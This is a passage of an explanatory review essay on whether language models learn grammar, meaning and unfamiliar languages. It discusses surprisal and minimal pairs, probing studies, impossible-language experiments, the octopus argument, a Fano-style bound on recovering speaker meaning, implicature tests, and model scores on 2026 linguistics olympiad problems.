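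Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people can judge a sentence without seeing another to compare it with. If surprisal reflects grammaticality, they argued, some cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cut-offs they found were right 58% and 60% of the time, about as often as the models' original answers. They also found that Hu and colleagues had given a model credit for replying "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as if it had chosen C for "correct". They gave only this example and no count, so it is hard to tell how much such replies contributed to the high scores.

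Later work also got good results by asking models for their judgments. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) had GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 rate 80 sets of English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones on all of the English items testing yes-or-no questions, such as "Will the boy who is crying go outside?", where the verb at the front has to come from the main clause. They also matched almost perfectly on English parasitic gaps, as in "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?", where the question word fills two empty places. On questions formed from two joined clauses, such as "Which book did John read and Mary review?", they matched on 83% of the English items but only 29% of the Norwegian ones.

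The low Norwegian score may show a real weakness in a language with less training text. But the expected ratings were Johnsen's own, and some are doubtful. The paper lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical in one place but describes such sentences as generally well formed in another. It also gives GPT-4's score on Norwegian yes-or-no questions as both 78% and 100%.

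### Why no cut-off works

The two sides' results are compatible, as Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show with a simple model of how sentences come about. A writer first has a message m, with probability P(m), and then usually expresses it grammatically but sometimes makes an error. Let ε be the small chance of an error and K the number of different errors the writer could make. The probabilities of the correct sentence and of a version with one particular error are then roughly

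P(correct) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(error) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε/K

Dividing the second by the first leaves ε/K. The probability of the message cancels out, which is why minimal pairs work. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the ungrammatical version is a thousand times less probable than the grammatical one.

When two sentences express different messages, the difference in their probabilities can reflect the messages rather than the grammar. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about more than one moon. Grammatical sentences can also be as long as you like, and their probabilities approach zero as they get longer. So for any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable. A cut-off on raw probability would therefore fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences,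 even for a model that had learned the grammar perfectly.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and a much larger Llama model chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a grammatical sentence chosen at random from the whole set scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It never exceeded 0.75, even after adjustments for sentence length and how common the words were.

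Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, raise a related problem. They gave eight models 50 sets of sentences like these:

- John was craving a glass of cold water.
- John was craving a glass of water cold.
- John was craving a glass of cold tears.
- John was craving a glass of cold laptops.

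The ungrammatical sentences had higher surprisal than the ordinary ones, but the grammatical sentences about things like laptops had higher surprisal still. In seven of the eight models, surprisal did not differ significantly between the ungrammatical sentences and the ones about things like tears. Leivada and colleagues compare surprisal to a diner's look of disgust, which can come from too much salt or too much oregano, so the look alone doesn't show that the food is too salty.

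This is a good argument against treating high surprisal as a sign of bad grammar, but it doesn't refute the use of minimal pairs. Replacing "water" with "laptops" changes the message, and the theory predicts that surprisal will change with it. Both sides now accept that probability and grammaticality are different. The remaining question is whether a model represents grammaticality in some form other than probability.

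### Grammaticality in a model's internal states

Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to extract information from the numbers that a model's layers compute for a sentence. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from existing collections of text and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then tested it on sentences that linguists had labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Most of the unacceptable sentences had subtler faults than the damaged copies.

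The probe separated these English sentences better than the model's own probabilities did. It did worse than the probabilities when both sentences in a pair were grammatical and one was merely less plausible, as one would expect if it had learned grammar specifically. It also worked to some extent in languages it was not trained on. For Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, the English-trained probe had an AUC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for probability. On Chinese, its AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.58 for probability, so it still misranked many sentences.

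In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged each model's internal numbers over many grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the direction from one average to the other. The position of a new sentence along that direction predicted whether it was grammatical. Directions calculated from one kind of error also worked for many other kinds and, to some degree, for other languages.

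These results count against the claim that models do not distinguish grammaticality from probability at all. Training on probable text seems to give a model information that tracks grammaticality separately, though imperfectly. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it when it writes.

Experiments that change a model's internal activity can test whether it judges grammar as people do. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) studies a type of sentence that linguists call a coordination island. English speakers accept "I know what he looked down and saw" but find "I know what he hates art and loves" odd, although both take "what" out of the second of two phrases joined by "and". Linguists have long used islands to argue for innate knowledge of grammar, because children get little evidence about which of these sentences are bad. People's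 ratings of such sentences vary by degrees, so marking each one simply right or wrong would miss much of the pattern.

Boguraev and Mahowald measured how strongly "what", compared with "that", made a model expect an empty place after the final verb instead of a word like "it". Across 33 pairs of joined phrases, this measure correlated with human ratings at 0.54 to 0.80, depending on which of the 25 models they tested. In three small models, they found the internal activity that produces this expectation in simple sentences such as "I saw what she got". Transferring this activity into the joined phrases had more effect where the model already treated the sentence as acceptable. The models seem to use one general mechanism for such sentences and block it to varying degrees. The intervention is better evidence of grammatical knowledge than a correlation alone because it changed which words the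 models predicted.

### Do models learn languages that people cannot?

A second complaint is that models learn too much. Many linguists believe that people are born able to learn only certain kinds of language. No known language, for example, puts a negative word a fixed number of words after the verb. An impossible language is one that people could not acquire normally, however much of it they heard. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT and similar programs can learn possible and impossible languages equally well, and so are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

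Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of English. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, some reversed them, and others used a counting rule. In one counting language, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural comes four words after the verb. The researchers measured learning by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between at each step. The models reached lower perplexity, and sooner, on the versions closest to normal English. Random shuffling was the hardest to learn. Reversal and counting were only slightly harder than the corresponding controls, and the models learned to expect the marker in the right place.

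The linguist Tim Hunter pointed out a flaw in the counting test. In the English-like control, the marker comes directly after the verb, so the models may have found the counting rule harder because the marker was farther from the verb, not because the rule required counting. Later evidence from small models is mixed. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) repeated the approach in nine languages with further alterations. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions about equally easily, and sometimes it did better on the impossible one. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 had much more trouble with reversed sentences than with natural ones, though this result comes from a single training run for each language.

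Results from larger models give Chomsky more support. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule based on counting words raised perplexity by 33% in GPT-2, 13% in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and 1.2% in a Qwen model with 14 billion. The exception was random shuffling, where the gap grew from 34% in the smallest Qwen model to 39% in the largest, which makes sense because random shuffling has no rule to learn. But the Llama and Qwen models had already been pretrained on ordinary text, so they only had to learn how the altered English differed from the English they knew, which is easier than learning an impossible language from scratch.

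The finding by Leivada and colleagues about cold laptops is about ungrammatical sentences in a language the models have already learned. Chomsky's claim is about which languages they could learn, so the finding doesn't settle this question, despite the paper's title.

There is less evidence that people cannot learn "impossible" languages than the word suggests. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that an often-cited study from 1993 had only one participant. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point out that people in another experiment did learn an artificial version of Italian with impossible rules. The brain's language areas became less active as they learned, which suggests that they were solving the rules as a puzzle. So people and models may differ more in how they learn such rules than in whether they can.

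Even if Chomsky is right, lacking human constraints does not limit what a model can write. Someone who could also learn reversed English would speak ordinary English just as well. The constraints matter for explaining why human languages are alike and how children learn them so quickly. They would matter for output if models without them kept writing sentences that no speaker would accept. Dentella and colleagues predict such errors but acknowledge that models' text is largely grammatical. A more likely disadvantage of having fewer constraints is that a learner needs more text.

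### Judging a language and using it

Lupyan argues that explicit judgements are the wrong test because what matters is how well people use language, and five-year-olds use it well without being able to make such judgements. Similarly, base models, which have only been through pretraining, seem unable to give explicit judgements, even though their probabilities reflect grammar. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, they also struggled to write ungrammatical sentences on request. These abilities appeared after further training on a small set of instructions and answers that contained no grammaticality judgements. This training probably taught the models how to answer questions about what they had already learned, since so little training is unlikely to have taught them English grammar.

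Dentella and colleagues give the best reply, which is that knowing a language includes knowing what it rules out. An English speaker says "I ate an apple" and rejects "I eated an apple", but fluent text is direct evidence only of the ability to produce correct sentences. The researchers add that if fluent text counts as evidence that a model knows grammar, bad judgements should count as evidence that it doesn't. If defenders of models can dismiss a test as unsuitable for machines whenever people pass it and models fail, no result could prove them wrong.

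The demand for a test that models could fail is fair, but the test does not have to be a yes-or-no question. Researchers can prompt a model to write sentences that need a rare construction, then count its mistakes. A model that had not learned what English rules out would make many mistakes, because it could not rely on familiar phrases. Minimal pairs are a version of this test, since they show which of two forms the model is more likely to write.

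Newer models also do well on the explicit questions. Critics of language models asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer the critics had intended and added that the answer depends on whether the one who pleases is the subject of the verb. One prompt proves little, but together with GPT-4's results on the original eighty sentences, it suggests that the failures of 2023 did not reflect a limit in principle.

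## Can a model recover what a speaker means from text alone?

A model can give a grammatical reply and still misunderstand what the speaker meant. That meaning often depends on things the words leave out, such as where the conversation takes place or what has just happened. Some researchers argue that no amount of text can teach a model to recover it, because text records what people said but not the things they were talking about.

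### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made this argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

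At first this works, because replies to small talk only have to fit the rest of the conversation. Later A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" with any object, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote when A mentioned similar things. A may well accept that. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer, since a good answer would require it to connect words accurately with things. (Bender and Koller also put the bear question to GPT-2, which did no better.)

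The argument behind the story has five steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, namely what speakers want to achieve with them, such as informing someone or making a request. Bender and Koller call these aims communicative intents.
2. To understand an expression is to work out the speaker's intent from it, with the help of the language's conventions, the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind.
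3. A system trained only to predict text receives only form, meaning the marks on the page.
4. Form alone does not carry enough information to reconstruct its relation to things outside language, however much of it there is.
5. So the system cannot learn meaning, and its use of language will eventually diverge from that of people who have learned it.

The last step contains two claims. The first is about whether a system has learned meaning, which depends heavily on the definition in step 1 and is a separate question from what the system can write. The second is a prediction that the system's use of language will diverge, and this prediction about behaviour makes the argument a case for a principled limit.

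Bender and Koller support step 4 with two more thought experiments. In the first, someone trains a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but never shows it what any program does, and then asks it to run one. In the second, someone trains a model on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, but say this is because the training data lacked exactly what a speaker of the language would need.

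They also point to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers pick up a new word from an adult who is paying attention to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. This evidence is about children, and a different kind of learner might get more out of trillions of words. Television also shows pictures along with the speech, so the German example suggests a need for interaction more than a need to see what the words refer to.

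Step 3 is weaker than it looks. Bender and Koller concede that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from the unit tests in GitHub code, which specify what output a program should give for a certain input. But they say the model's developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret such tests. It is unclear why, since the link between inputs and outputs is itself a pattern in the text. Ordinary writing contains similar material, such as questions followed by answers and instructions followed by accounts of what happened.

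The octopus also has less to learn from than a language model. It overheard only two people, whereas a model's training text describes bears, sticks and weapons many times. Bender and Koller say the amount of text is irrelevant, because people constantly have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system that hasn't learned meaning can only store replies. A system that generalises can write a fitting reply to a message it has never seen, and models routinely produce sentences that are not in their training data.

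Even if all five steps of the argument were sound, it would apply only to base models trained on text alone. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, and they accept that other kinds of training data could teach some meaning. Post-training goes beyond predicting text, and developers often train chatbots on images too.

Bender and Koller acknowledge that a system that learned to translate accurately from separate texts in two languages, with no example translations, would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. With that reply, no success by a model could count against their claim about meaning, but they give up their prediction about behaviour.

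### How much an utterance leaves open

The octopus argument gives no way to calculate how much is missing from text. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, try to supply one using information theory. They represent a single act of communication by the speaker's intended meaning (M), the utterance (U) and the context (C). The context is everything apart from the current utterance, including the place, the people and what they said earlier.

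The conditional entropy H(M|U) measures how uncertain M remains, on average, for someone who knows U. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely meanings amount to two bits. This uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

The first part, H(M|U,C), is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who has the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is usually small, because people generally understand each other. The second part, I(M;C|U), is the uncertainty that the context removes. In one of the artificial languages they built to test the theory, some utterances leave ten meanings equally likely, but the context includes a number that identifies the right one. For those utterances, the first part is zero and the second is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

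Now suppose that a reader, human or machine, tries to identify M from U alone. If there are |M| possible meanings and the reader is right with probability p, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

Here H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Because p appears on both sides, we find the ceiling by searching for the largest p that satisfies the inequality.

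The proof uses a standard result called Fano's inequality. To tell someone the intended meaning after they have heard the reader's guess, you first have to say whether the guess was right, which takes H₂(p) bits on average. If it was wrong, you also have to say which of the other |M| − 1 meanings was intended, which takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. Together these must cover all the uncertainty that the utterance left, so if it left a lot, the reader must often be wrong. Training can't overcome this limit, because a model computes its internal numbers from the utterance, so they can't contain more information about the speaker's meaning than the utterance did.

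Suppose "It's cold in here" has five possible meanings: the speaker wants someone to close the window, wants a blanket, wants to leave, is complaining about the heating, or is just making a remark. Then log₂(|M| − 1) = log₂ 4 = 2. If the words alone leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty, the largest p that satisfies the inequality is 0.694, so no reader can be right more than about 69% of the time. If context, such as the speaker looking at an open window, cuts the uncertainty to 0.2 bits, the limit rises to about 98%. If the words gave no information about which of the five was meant, the limit would be 20%, the same as for a random guess.

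Even the best possible reader may fall short of the 69% ceiling. A reader can reach it if one meaning has a probability of 0.694 and the other four share the rest equally. But the uncertainty is also 1.5 bits if three of the meanings have probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter, and then the best guess is right only half the time.

### Pronouns and colours

Cheng and Cotterell tested the theory on two kinds of real language. The first was Mandarin, whose speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it clear. After dinner, someone can ask "have chewing gum?" to mean "do you have chewing gum?". They collected 904,996 short television subtitles with exactly one pronoun, either stated or left out. Speakers left it out in 20.3% of them.

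The researchers gave six models with 2 to 14 billion weights a sample of the subtitles, without the scene or the surrounding dialogue, and trained probes to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker had intended. They calculated that accuracy could reach at most about 93%. A simple baseline, which copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time, and the probes did little better. Three of the models had also been trained on images, but this could hardly help because they were not shown the programmes.

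The 93% figure may be too low for a reader of the whole subtitle. Cheng and Cotterell count only 13 possible forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a missing pronoun, so their calculation seems to ignore all the other words. Those words can help, since "had dinner yet?" is much more likely to be about "you" than about "I". They also did not test people on the isolated subtitles. They assume that Chinese speakers who have the context easily find the pronoun, which is plausible but doesn't show how people would do under the models' conditions.

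The second test used records of a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One describes a chip, and the other has to click on it. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. The models received only the description, such as "darkish red", and a probe had to estimate the exact colour. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour, on a scale from 0 to 1 in each of three dimensions. The calculated ceiling was 70%, and every model stayed below it. The listeners had a much easier task, since they only had to choose between three chips.

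The theorem behind the 70% ceiling has a flaw. To handle a continuous range of colours, Cheng and Cotterell pick a set of widely spaced reference colours. They assume that a guess close to the true colour has the same nearest reference colour, but this fails when the true colour is about halfway between two reference colours. For example, the reference points could be 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a true value equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51. A reader who always guesses 0.5 would always succeed, but the formula gives a ceiling of about 77%. The colour result is therefore an estimate, but the theorem for a finite set of meanings holds.

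### What the bound covers

That theorem applies to any reader who has only the utterance, including people. A native Mandarin speaker given only one of the subtitles would face the same limit as a model. The theorem therefore can't show that models are worse at language than people are, unless people have information that the models lack.

A prompt can supply much of the context missing from an utterance. Context in Cheng and Cotterell's sense includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot normally receives along with each new message. A user can also describe the situation, for example by writing that two friends have just finished dinner and one of them turns to the other. The model then reads part of the context C as well as the utterance U, which raises the limit on how well it can recover the speaker's meaning. Cheng and Cotterell leave the size of this effect to future work. A model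 that only reads text still misses a speaker's tone of voice or where they are pointing, as does a person reading the same text.

The paper's title makes a claim about learning a language, which is harder to derive from the theorem. Cheng and Cotterell connect the two by arguing that a system cannot learn what it cannot represent. But someone can know Mandarin and still be unable to tell which pronoun a stranger left out. A competent speaker would say that several pronouns were possible, or ask. Most sentences in a model's training text also appear alongside other sentences that provide context. A novel, for example, usually makes clear who is speaking and where they are, and often what they meant.

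Cheng and Cotterell also cite a 2021 proof by William Merrill and colleagues that, for some context-dependent languages, even a perfect learner with unlimited text cannot work out which expressions have the same meaning. The existence of such languages does not show that English is one of them.

### Lawns and pizza

Tests of implicature can show whether models use the context a prompt supplies. Implicature is the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what speakers convey without stating it. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" suggests that you will get nothing if you don't mow it. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" suggests that the pizza is there whether you are hungry or not. Linguists call the second type a biscuit conditional, after a well-known example.

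Neither suggestion follows in standard logic, where "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. The first sentence leaves open whether you get the money if you don't mow the lawn, and the second leaves open whether there is pizza if you aren't hungry.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and 313 people on both types, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They recruited native speakers online and excluded anyone who reported a language disorder or described themselves as neurodivergent. In the critical items, the condition was false. In one, Mary had promised Paul €50 if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn had not been mowed. The question was whether, based on what Mary said, it was true that Paul got the money. The expected answer was "no", whereas for the pizza it was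 "yes".

In control items, where the condition was true and the context settled the answer, models did as well as people. In the critical items they did much worse:

| | Expected answer, lawn type | Expected answer, pizza type |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Typical model (approximate) | 40% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 6% | 47% |

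The figures for a typical model are approximate because they come from the coefficients of the paper's statistical analysis. They also combine two very different patterns. Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the logical definition of "if". Eight others, including Llama 3.3, treated every "if" as "if and only if", which gave the expected answer for the lawn but the wrong one for the pizza. Falcon tended to say "yes" to everything. Accuracy did not differ significantly between open and closed models, or between models trained for reasoning and those that weren't.

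Morosi and colleagues explain the results by a "decontextualization bias", a tendency to prefer literal meaning when it conflicts with what the context suggests. They attribute this bias to models not learning language in real situations. They add that models may still be able to recover what a speaker means, but that scale alone does not produce this ability.

The scoring is a problem for this explanation. "Mary's promise doesn't tell us" is a correct answer to the question about Paul, and so is the equivalent answer about the pizza, but neither was the expected answer. The researchers sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but models' answers only into true and false, and it is unclear how they scored a model's answer that it could not tell. Gemini's very low scores on both types are hard to explain unless they always marked such answers wrong. The expected answer about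 the pizza is also a weak standard, since 43% of people's answers did not match it.

Linguists disagree about whether the lawn inference is an implicature. *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives* reports that Noveck and colleagues object to this view, arguing that an implicature should take extra effort to work out and that experiments have not found that extra effort. According to *The Processing of Negation and Polarity*, some researchers have also suggested that threats and promises, such as the lawn sentence, are especially likely to make people read "if" as "if and only if".

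A bias towards literal readings also can't explain why eight models read "if and only if" into the pizza sentence, because that reading adds something the words don't say. A better description is that most models applied one rule to both types, while people were more likely to tell them apart.

The 25 models included some small ones, which lowered the average somewhat. Among them were Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B and DistilBERT, which predates the chatbot era and got none of the critical items right. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also scored low, and they were among the strongest models available when the researchers ran the tests in October and November 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, and testing those on the same items would show whether the pattern has lasted.

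### Other tests of implied meaning

A second experiment found errors of the opposite kind. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) asked models what the same question implies in different situations. When a father sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a game, he is telling her to stop and do it. A panicked student who asks classmates the same question is admitting to not having done it. Each item gave a question, a situation and five possible meanings, and the wrong options were meanings that the question could have in other situations.

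On 400 hard items, people averaged 88%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65% and GPT-5 62%. Many of the models' mistakes came from reading too much into the question. In one item, an older sibling confidently offers to carry some shopping for a younger one who is struggling with it. People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the answer saying that the younger sibling clearly couldn't manage alone. It had apparently given too much weight to the word "confidently".

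The way Arai and Ren selected the items exaggerates the gap. They kept only items on which at least four out of five people agreed, and took the majority's choice as the right answer. If the human average comes from the same people, it could hardly have been below 80%. For the hard set, they favoured items on which people had disagreed with models or with the answer GPT-4o had written when it generated the item. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82%.

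Better prompts can reduce some of the weakness, so that part is clearly not a limit in principle. Arai and Ren tried prompts that told models to interpret speakers charitably, to avoid conclusions that the situation did not support, or to work from the question through the situation to the speaker's intent. With these prompts, the small model GPT-5 nano improved from 41% to 73% on the full set. Larger models gained little or nothing, so their remaining errors need another explanation.

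*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models, including the newer GPT-5.4, detect when a speaker takes an implication back. For example, Bo asks Aya whether there is anything to help with, and Aya says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could buy them. If Aya adds that Cai must have got round to it by now, the implication disappears.

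On short dialogues like this one, people recognised 91% of the implications, and the best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, recognised 81%. On transcripts of real telephone conversations, people recognised 78%. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%, and the others scored below chance. Models matched people on sentences with "some", which usually implies "not all". But two of the models scored 100% on these items even when the researchers removed the sentence. A claim such as "not all places tax them heavily" is likely to be true anyway, so a model can get it right without interpreting what anyone said.

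People and models had slightly different tasks. People rated how likely each implication was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted an implication as recognised if its ratings were above the participants' own averages. Half of the items each person rated included a remark that took the implication back, which lowered those averages. A middling rating could therefore count as recognition, while models had to answer "true" or "false", with no option in between.

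The way the researchers measured changes in the model's answers raises a similar doubt. On the telephone conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its answer 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but its answers shifted in the right direction only 32% of the time when a remark strengthened the implication or took it back. The researchers estimated the model's probabilities by asking each question ten times. If all ten answers were already "true", strengthening the implication could not raise the estimated probability of "true", and if all ten were "false", taking the implication back could not lower it. This may explain some of the cases where the answers did not shift.

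All three experiments asked models to judge an implication, whereas in conversation people show they have understood a hint by what they say next. Bo might offer to buy the drinks, then withdraw the offer on hearing that Cai has probably bought them. Arai and Ren suggest testing whether models' own replies fit what the speaker implied. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also suggest this test, but decided against it because people would have had to assess every reply by hand.

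## Can a model work out a language it has barely seen?

The tests so far have been in languages with plenty of text online, such as English, Spanish and Mandarin. A common criticism of language models is that they only recombine text they were trained on. This is hard to check in a widely written language, because the training text probably includes something similar to almost any sentence. In a language with very little text, a model has few phrases to recombine and must work out the words and rules from the examples in the prompt.

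### How a linguistics puzzle works

Here is a small puzzle in an invented language:

- *mok tirin pela* – The dog sees the bird.
- *tiri sanun daka* – The bird hears the child.
- *sanu moken dakati* – The child heard the dog.

How would you say "The dog saw the child"?

The first two sentences share the piece "tiri", and their translations both mention a bird, so "tiri" must mean "bird". The word takes the ending -n when the bird is seen but not when the bird hears something, so -n seems to mark whoever is seen or heard. In the same way, "sanu" is the child and "mok" is the dog, and the ending becomes -en after a consonant. The verb comes last, and -ti puts it in the past. The answer is "mok sanun pelati". The word "pelati" is not in any of the examples, so the answer can't be copied from them.

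Translating the language into English is easier than writing it. Someone who never noticed the -n could still translate "sanu tirin pelati" from the three stems, the past ending and the word order, but to write the language they would need the right ending on every word.

Puzzles like this come from linguistics olympiads, which are contests for school students. The organisers choose languages that contestants are unlikely to know, and each problem contains everything needed to solve it. At the International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL), students have six hours for five problems worth 20 points each. They must also explain the rules they found, and the jury gives separate points for these explanations.

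### A gold-medal score

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five problems from the individual contest of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which the olympiad had kept secret. The problems covered spelling and sounds in Central Alaskan Yup'ik, colour words in Yélî Dnye, sentence structure in Iquito, family terms in Sakurabiat and verb forms in Komnzo.

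Members of the official jury then graded five systems with the marking schemes they had used for the students. At least two jurors marked each problem separately and then settled their differences, as at the contest, although they worked remotely. They did not know which model had written which answers. Four of the five systems scored as follows:

| | Yup'ik | Yélî Dnye | Iquito | Sakurabiat | Komnzo | Total |
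|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 19 | 16 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 9 | 15 | 13 | 10.5 | 60.5 |
| Four mid-size open models combined | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 20.3 |
| Best small model | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.9 |

A gold medal required at least 70.0 points and a silver 58.4. Claude would have come fourth among 255 contestants, 14 of whom won gold, according to the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Bucharest 2026* (2026). The combined entry's score is the highest the four open models could have achieved together, because the researchers used the answer key to pick the best answer to each question. It still fell well short of the 35.3 points needed for an honourable mention. The small model had won an open competition in which each entry had to run on a single modest graphics chip within half an hour.

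The researchers chose Claude and Gemini for grading because they had the highest automatic scores on the same problems, so Claude might have had a lucky run. But its automatic score averaged 60.1 over three repeated runs, close to the 61.0 it originally scored before the researchers cleaned up its formatting.

Komnzo was also much harder to write than to read, according to the automatic scores. Translating Komnzo into English was the task the top ten small entries solved best, but all ten scored zero on translating English into Komnzo. Large models scored only about 28.5% in that direction. The comparison is less clear for the proprietary models. They failed at translating Komnzo into English according to the automatic score, but the jury gave Claude 16 out of 20 for the whole problem. Students had to translate some items "in all possible ways", and the scoring program may have marked some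 good answers wrong.

In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) had found the same imbalance in earlier models. Those models also did worse on languages that build words from many meaningful parts, like -n and -ti in the invented puzzle. When the researchers marked the boundaries between the parts, the better models improved. Tokenization often splits an unfamiliar word in the wrong places, which may be part of the problem.

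The jury noticed that students tended to find one compact set of rules for a whole problem, while models explained each question separately and sometimes contradicted themselves. Gemini's explanation for one question was that Yélî Dnye speakers form words for objects by doubling colour words. For a later question about how they form colour words, it correctly answered that they double some words and use comparisons for others. The prompt probably made this inconsistency more likely, since it required a separate explanation for each question.

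The models were also wordier than students and often gave an example sentence where the jury wanted a rule. They missed some broad patterns. For example, no model found the -a- that marks the non-recent past in Komnzo verbs. Gemini divided one Komnzo verb wrongly, then invented a sound change to make its analysis fit. So even good models can give correct answers without a full account of the grammar behind them.

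### Did the models already know the languages?

Because the problems were secret, the models could not have memorised the answers, but their training data might have included text in or about the languages. Large collections of web text contain less than a megabyte each of documents labelled as Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye, and English Wikipedia has short articles on all five languages. Neacşu (2026) notes in *The Linguistics Olympiads* that Komnzo also featured in the 2024 contest, so the training data may have included a solved Komnzo problem. Students may have seen one too, since they usually train on past problems.

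Models did worst on the Yélî Dnye problem, even though that language has one of the more detailed Wikipedia articles, which suggests that this exposure doesn't explain the results. But five languages are too few to establish a pattern, so Sánchez and colleagues also tested models' knowledge of the languages directly. They wrote 33 multiple-choice questions about the languages, such as where people speak them, and 40 in which models had to pick the real word from four strings.

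Claude answered 84.8% of the fact questions and 52.5% of the word questions correctly, while the open model Kimi K2.6 answered 93.9% and 72.5%. Guessing would give 25%. Yet Claude did better on the olympiad problems, with an automatic score of 75.1 against Kimi's 45.2. Across nine models, the correlation between knowledge and problem-solving was only 0.38. The word questions may also overstate the models' vocabulary, because some of the wrong options were scrambled letters that a model could rule out without any knowledge of the language.

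In another check, the researchers removed each language's name and background information from the problems. Claude's automatic score fell by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.2 to a rise of 10.0), and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 5.6 (from a fall of 16.2 to a rise of 3.9). Both intervals are consistent with no effect or a fairly large one. Only Yélî Dnye showed a clear drop, averaging 5.8 points. Its name gives away part of an answer, because "dnye" means "language" and one item was the phrase for "English language".

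A model can still recognise a language by its words when the name is removed, so prior knowledge may have helped somewhat. But models are very unlikely to have assembled most of these answers from remembered phrases. They recombined pieces of words from the prompt using rules they had inferred, as the students did.

### What changed since the earlier tests

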